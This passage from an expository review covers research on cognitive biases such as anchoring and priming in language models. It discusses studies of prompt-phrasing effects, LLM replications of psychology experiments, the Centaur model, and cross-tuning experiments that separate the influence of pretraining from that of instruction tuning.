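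The wording of the prompt may matter more than any of these. Bose describes a 2026 study by Pagliaro that tested eight models for eleven biases and separated the uncertainty due to random sampling from that due to phrasing, which was larger for most biases. Many effects were significant when the analysis treated each answer as an observation, but not under a stricter test that compared phrasings. Anchoring on factual quantities was weak, which agrees with the zero effects Bose reports.

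Suppose that four phrasings of a question give anchoring indices of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and that researchers run each one 1,000 times. They will know the index for each phrasing very precisely, but they will have only four observations from which to predict the index for a new phrasing. The average is 0.225, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.58, so it is not significantly different from zero.

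This also makes overall bias scores hard to interpret. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) measured bias rates between 17.8% and 57.3% across 45 models, and found that the rates changed with the amount of detail in the prompt. Bose planned to give each experiment a single replication score, but dropped the idea because it hid the difference between an effect that requires a name and one that occurs only when the model doesn't know the answer.

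Simple scoring problems can distort results. In Bose's experiment on whether people favour their own group, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between groups up to 23.8% of the time without a personality, but no more than 4.4% of the time with one. Bose's software at first recorded the refusals as unreadable answers because they contained curly apostrophes and its list of refusal phrases didn't. Dropping the refusals would have left very different samples in the conditions Bose wanted to compare. The anchoring test had few refusals, but Bose used medians because a few estimates were so large that an average would have been meaningless.

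### Large replications with models

Several teams have tested how often models reproduce published findings in general. In the largest of these studies, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran 156 experiments from psychology and management on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

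The models also produced a statistically significant result 68% to 83% of the time in experiments where people had shown no effect. They were therefore about as likely to show an effect whether or not people had shown one. A significant result from one of these models is very weak evidence of whether people would show an effect.

The direction of the effect is more informative. If a replicated effect had to have the same direction as the original, models that shifted in random directions would have succeeded at most half the time. A rate of 73% to 81% means the models usually shifted the way people did.

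Cui and colleagues also found that the models' effects were too large, at two to three times the human values when measured with Fisher's *z*, a transformed correlation. A correlation of 0.2 in people would correspond to about 0.38 to 0.54 in the models.

Li Ning, one of the researchers, explained the extra effects in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. People are distracted and differ from one another, while repeated calls to a model all come from the same system, so the model's answers vary less within each group. Suppose two groups of 100 differ by 0.1 points on a rating scale. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, as they might in people, Cohen's *d* is 0.07 and the test statistic is 0.47, far from significant. If the standard deviation is 0.2, as it might be in a model, *d* is 0.5 and the test statistic is 3.5, highly significant.

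*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) tested models on 14 studies from Many Labs 2. At low temperatures, which make a model's choice of tokens less random, the answers hardly varied and the effect sizes were too large. Higher temperatures produced more unusable answers.

Low variation may not fully explain the extra effects. Published papers mostly report that the experimenter's manipulation worked, so a model could learn to expect an effect from almost any manipulation. That expectation can be very misleading, as in behavioural priming, where independent teams failed to replicate a long run of published successes. The extra effects are still evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation, because a model that recalled each paper's result would have shown no effect where the paper reported none.

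Cui and colleagues also adapted the materials. According to Tsinghua University, the models sometimes misunderstood familiar concepts or gave identical answers, so the team added explanations and instructions to simulate a varied population. New wording makes it harder for a model to recall the original, but it also lets researchers try different versions until one works.

*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), a study of media research, found a larger gap between main effects and interactions. It reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). Interactions are harder to detect in human studies too, and the published ones may be less reliable. Interactions are also harder to guess. A model that has learned that people like praise can predict the main effect of praise, but not whether the effect will be stronger for new employees than for experienced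 ones.

### When a learned habit is a real disposition

A model's behaviour can be real even if the model learned it from text. Mina and colleagues note that biases in people typically come from learned behaviour or from limits on how much information they can process. If a model has learned from quizzes that the number in a question is usually close to the answer, it will follow misleading numbers even in questions that nobody has asked before. A user will get the same wrong estimate whether psychologists call the cause a bias or a habit. But a model's recall of a particular experiment matters only to people who run that experiment.

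New questions are therefore the obvious test, but researchers disagree about how far models can go beyond what they have learned. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models cannot simulate people in scenarios too far from their training data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) provide the best opposing evidence in *Centaur*. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B, also called Centaur, on more than 10 million choices that people had made in 160 experiments, then tested whether it could predict choices in experiments that differed from those in its training data. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person made, calculated from the paper's log-likelihoods.

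| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Structure (a third option in a gambling task) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | Not tested |

The regularities Centaur learned from human data carried over to tasks it hadn't seen. Some tests were less new than others, because its training had included gambling tasks with more than three options.

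Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, showed that a model can predict people's choices well for the wrong reasons. They removed the instructions from four tasks on which Centaur had done well, and it still predicted better than the specialised models on all four. It did so again when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, although a model that followed instructions would have predicted only "J". When they left only the list of past choices, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on two of the four tasks. It did better with the full text, so it was using some of the information they had removed. But people tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and Liu and Ding suggest that patterns like these account for much of Centaur's success.

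The equivalent check for anchoring is to change the task so that the shift should disappear, for example by giving an anchor for a building's height and asking for its width, or by saying that the number is random. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation*, Qwen3-8B's estimates moved almost all the way to the anchor even when it was random, on a set of questions that included 20 new ones. Memory of the human experiments is an unlikely explanation, because a model imitating people would have moved only about half as far. Qwen3-8B may have been repeating the last number it was given, which would be cruder than human anchoring but would still mislead anyone relying on its estimates.

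## Swapping training data to find where a bias comes from

A model whose answers shift toward irrelevant numbers could have acquired this bias in pretraining or in instruction tuning. Comparing finished models can't show which stage caused it, because the models usually differ in both. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of the two stages by swapping instruction data between models, a method they call cross-tuning.

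The researchers tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data. Tulu-2, OLMo's usual set, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. Flan, T5's usual set, covers over 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. OLMo tuned on Flan should resemble T5 tuned on Flan if instruction data determines a model's biases, or OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 if the pretrained model does.

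Chance also affects training, for example through the order of the examples, so the researchers trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 12 models. To save computing power, they used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) instead of the whole model.

### From two prompts to a bias score

The researchers scored every model on 32 biases. The tests for 30 of them, including anchoring, come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), with 1,000 pairs of prompts per bias. In one anchoring pair, the model plays a manager at a semiconductor company who is allocating testing equipment to a new protocol. In the control prompt, the model chooses what share to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The treatment prompt adds a question before that choice: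 "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?"

In its simple form, the score is:

$$\text{score} = k \cdot \frac{\text{control answer} - \text{treatment answer}}{\text{larger of the two answers}}$$

Here $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a bias in the expected direction. If a model answers 50% without the anchor and 70% with it, $k$ is −1 and the score is 20/70, or about 0.29.

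This form gives the wrong sign for low anchors. If the anchor is 20% and the model's answer falls from 50% to 40%, the answer has moved towards the anchor but the score is −0.20. Malberg and colleagues also give a general form, which replaces each answer with its distance from a reference value. If that value is the anchor, the distances are 30 and 20 percentage points, and the score is (30 − 20)/30, or 0.33. The answer has moved a third of the way to the anchor, so this version is roughly comparable to an anchoring index.

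As with other unexplained anchors, a positive score doesn't necessarily mean a mistake, because a manager could reasonably take 74% as a hint.

### Which models resemble each other

To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues listed each model's 32 scores in order. They call this list a bias vector. Two models with similar biases have vectors that are close together, so the question becomes which way of grouping the models puts similar ones together. One measure of this is the silhouette score, which is the average over all models of:

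$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\text{larger of } a \text{ and } b}$$

Here $a$ is a model's average distance from the others in its own group, and $b$ is its average distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means the grouping has little relation to the models' biases. Where the data allowed it, the researchers also ran a more detailed version with a separate score for each of 200 scenarios per bias.

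| Grouping | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By an algorithm given no labels | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

When each bias had one score, grouping by pretrained model scored nearly four times as high as grouping by instruction data, but its score of 0.104 is still low. Models with different pretraining were on average only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, and the difference for instruction data was about 4%. Instruction data still had a statistically significant effect in the more detailed version.

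The last column of the table shows a check using six models that other groups had tuned in full, without LoRA. Three started from Llama 2 and three from Mistral, and each was tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The pattern was the same, but there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect grouping would arise by chance one time in ten.

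Cross-tuning also can't show that the pretraining text is responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, and the researchers swapped only the instruction data. They considered pretraining the same model on different texts but rejected this as too expensive.

The random seed considerably affected individual biases. The standard deviation across the three seeds, averaged over all 32 biases, was between 0.08 and 0.13 for the four combinations, and many of the biases were no larger than that. With its three seeds, T5 tuned on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns, so a researcher who trained only one of these models could have reported either a clear bias or its opposite.

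### The anchoring scores on their own

An average over 32 biases may not describe anchoring, so its scores are worth extracting from the full results.

| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Score for each seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.14, −0.03, 0.02 | 0.04 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.13, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.16, 0.10, 0.19 | 0.15 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.28, 0.29, −0.01 | 0.18 |

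The six T5 models have an average anchoring score of about 0.17, and the six OLMo models average about 0.06. The six models tuned on Tulu-2 and the six tuned on Flan both average about 0.12. Anchoring therefore seems to follow the overall pattern, varying with the pretrained model but not with the instruction set.

The evidence is weak, though, because there are so few models. If each model counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between T5 and OLMo runs from about −0.02 to 0.23. The lack of a gap between the instruction sets is just as uncertain, since the data would also fit a difference of 0.15 in either direction. Two of the T5 models tuned on Tulu-2 anchored clearly, but another that differed only in its random seed did not anchor at all.

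There was also little anchoring to explain in the cross-tuning study. Google's original Flan-T5 scored 0.33, and the versions that the researchers trained to approximate it scored about half that. By comparison, Malberg and colleagues found an average score of 0.39 across 20 models available in 2024, with a range of −0.05 to 0.67. The cross-tuning researchers also reported no anchoring scores for OLMo and T5 before tuning. Better evidence that anchoring can arise in pretraining comes from models such as GPT-2 and the pretrained versions of Llama and Qwen, which already shift towards anchors.

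### Why instruction tuning can still strengthen a bias

*Instructed to Bias* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, seems to suggest the opposite. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning mostly strengthened biases, though they didn't test anchoring. The score for the certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble worth more on average, rose from 0.03 in Mistral to 0.29 in its tuned version. The score for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, rose from −0.03 in T5 to 0.50 in Flan-T5 for valid arguments.

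The two findings are compatible because *Instructed to Bias* tested whether a bias grows when a model is tuned, while the cross-tuning study tested which tuned models end up alike. The scores for belief bias on valid arguments show how both findings can be true.

| Pretrained model | Before tuning | Tuned on Tulu-2 (average) | Tuned on Flan (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
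| T5 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Neither model showed much bias before tuning. Afterwards, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever instruction data they were tuned on. The pretrained model therefore determined the direction of the bias that tuning brought out.

Part of the increase may also come from how researchers test pretrained models. *Instructed to Bias* scored them by the probability of each listed answer, but scored tuned models by the text they wrote. The pretrained GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, so its scores may be low only because it wasn't doing the task. When the researchers gave pretrained Mistral some examples of the question format, its certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as in the tuned version. The other pretrained models still had low scores with examples, so format can't explain the whole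 increase.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a similar problem with cues, additions to a prompt that point to a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B." They counted how often a cue made a model switch away from a correct answer. Four of their six pretrained models got few questions right in a chat format, so they had few correct answers to switch from. In plain text, pretrained models often followed cues. This difference between formats could explain why *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reported that pretrained models almost never follow cues.

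Gupta and colleagues then tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. In the chat format, the tuned model followed cues at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. In plain text, tuning made four of the six models they compared less likely to follow cues than their pretrained versions, and only one more likely. But the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, strengthened the influence of cues in 12 of 13 tests.

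A cue is more like another person's prediction than a number from a slot machine, so these results may not carry over to irrelevant anchors. They do suggest testing pretrained and tuned models in a single format that both can handle before attributing a bias to tuning.

How much tuning seems to matter also depends on how many ways researchers word a question. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked the newer Olmo 3 to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, at each stage of its training. Some strong preferences persisted when the researchers put the same question in 30 everyday situations. The model had such preferences on 9.8% of the questions after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of training. Preferences that depended on the original wording grew from 8.0% of the questions to 38.9%. Researchers who used only the original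 wording would have attributed most of the final bias to later training. Anchoring might follow the same pattern, but nobody has yet tracked it this way.

### Priming through training

A single training text can also produce something like priming. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted one odd text at a time into a model's training. One text said that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model was also more likely to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

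The researchers did this with 1,320 texts, each built around one of 12 key words, and measured the effect on other sentences about the same general theme:

$$\text{priming score} = \text{average of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{key word} \mid \text{unrelated sentence})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{key word} \mid \text{unrelated sentence})}$$

A score of 1 means no change. If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio for that sentence is 100.

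The best predictor of this score was the probability the model gave the key word in the new text before training on that text. Priming was common when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and rare when it was higher. The pattern held within each of the 12 words, so it wasn't just a difference between rare words such as "vermilion" and common ones such as "purple". It also appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and three presentations of a text were enough to produce it.

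To test whether surprise causes the priming, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts with the strongest effects so that intermediate statements led up to the key word and made it less surprising. The rewrites typically cut the priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the text. Discarding the largest 8% of the changes to PaLM 2's weights cut the score by 96%.

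Nobody knows why surprise has this effect. One idea is that a model has to change more to memorise a surprising text, and that the change also affects other sentences. Memorisation and priming rose together in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

Priming by training differs from priming by a prompt. When "doctor" in a prompt makes "nurse" more likely, the model's weights stay the same, and the effect is gone in a new conversation. Training changes the weights, so "vermilion" stays more likely in every later conversation, even without a prime in the prompt. A control prompt can't detect this because it runs on the same altered weights, so researchers need to compare the model with a copy from before the training. When Sun and colleagues put the texts in a prompt instead, the key word's initial probability predicted the amount of priming much less well.

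### What pretraining might supply

If anchoring does begin in pretraining, a model could learn it from the text in at least two ways. One is imitation. People write down anchored judgements, such as valuations that stay close to an asking price, and a model that learns to predict their writing will reproduce the pattern. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) argues more generally that a model good at approximating human text will also capture its writers' biases.

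The other possible source of the bias is relevance. Numbers that appear close together in text often concern the same thing, so a nearby number helps predict the next one even if every writer is rational. Suppose that 80% of nearby numbers are relevant and should get a weight of 0.6, while the rest should get none. If both kinds vary equally and a model can't tell them apart, it should give every number a weight of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. An irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine, would then shift the model's estimates about as much as the anchors shifted those of Jacowitz and Kahneman's students.

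Earlier studies describe effects that don't require a model to imitate people. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) links another model bias to the structure of text, because Wikipedia more often puts a name before its description than after it. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), a small model trained on arithmetic helped predict human decisions about risk and delayed rewards. But the researchers fitted the predictions to human choices, so the result doesn't show that the model itself would choose as people do.

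The slot-machine results for Llama and Qwen slightly favour the relevance explanation, since people barely respond to such incidental numbers. However, simple repetition could also explain the results.

Researchers could test this directly by training small models from scratch on artificial text about invented quantities. They could include or leave out two kinds of passage: ones in which characters' guesses follow irrelevant numbers, and factual ones in which nearby numbers are related. They would then show each model a number described as random and ask it about new quantities.

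| Training text contains | Prediction if imitation is the cause | Prediction if relevance is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored guesses and related numbers | Anchoring | Anchoring |
| Anchored guesses only | Anchoring | Little or none |
| Related numbers only | Little or none | Anchoring |
| Neither | None | None |

The models would need some knowledge of each quantity, and each version of the text would need several seeds. Anchored guesses in the text could also teach a model that nearby numbers are relevant, because a nearby number helps to predict each guess. The test should therefore include both "Ana guesses that the river is ..." and "The river is ...". A model that has learned to imitate people's guesses should anchor mainly in the first sentence, while one that has learned that nearby numbers are relevant should anchor in both.
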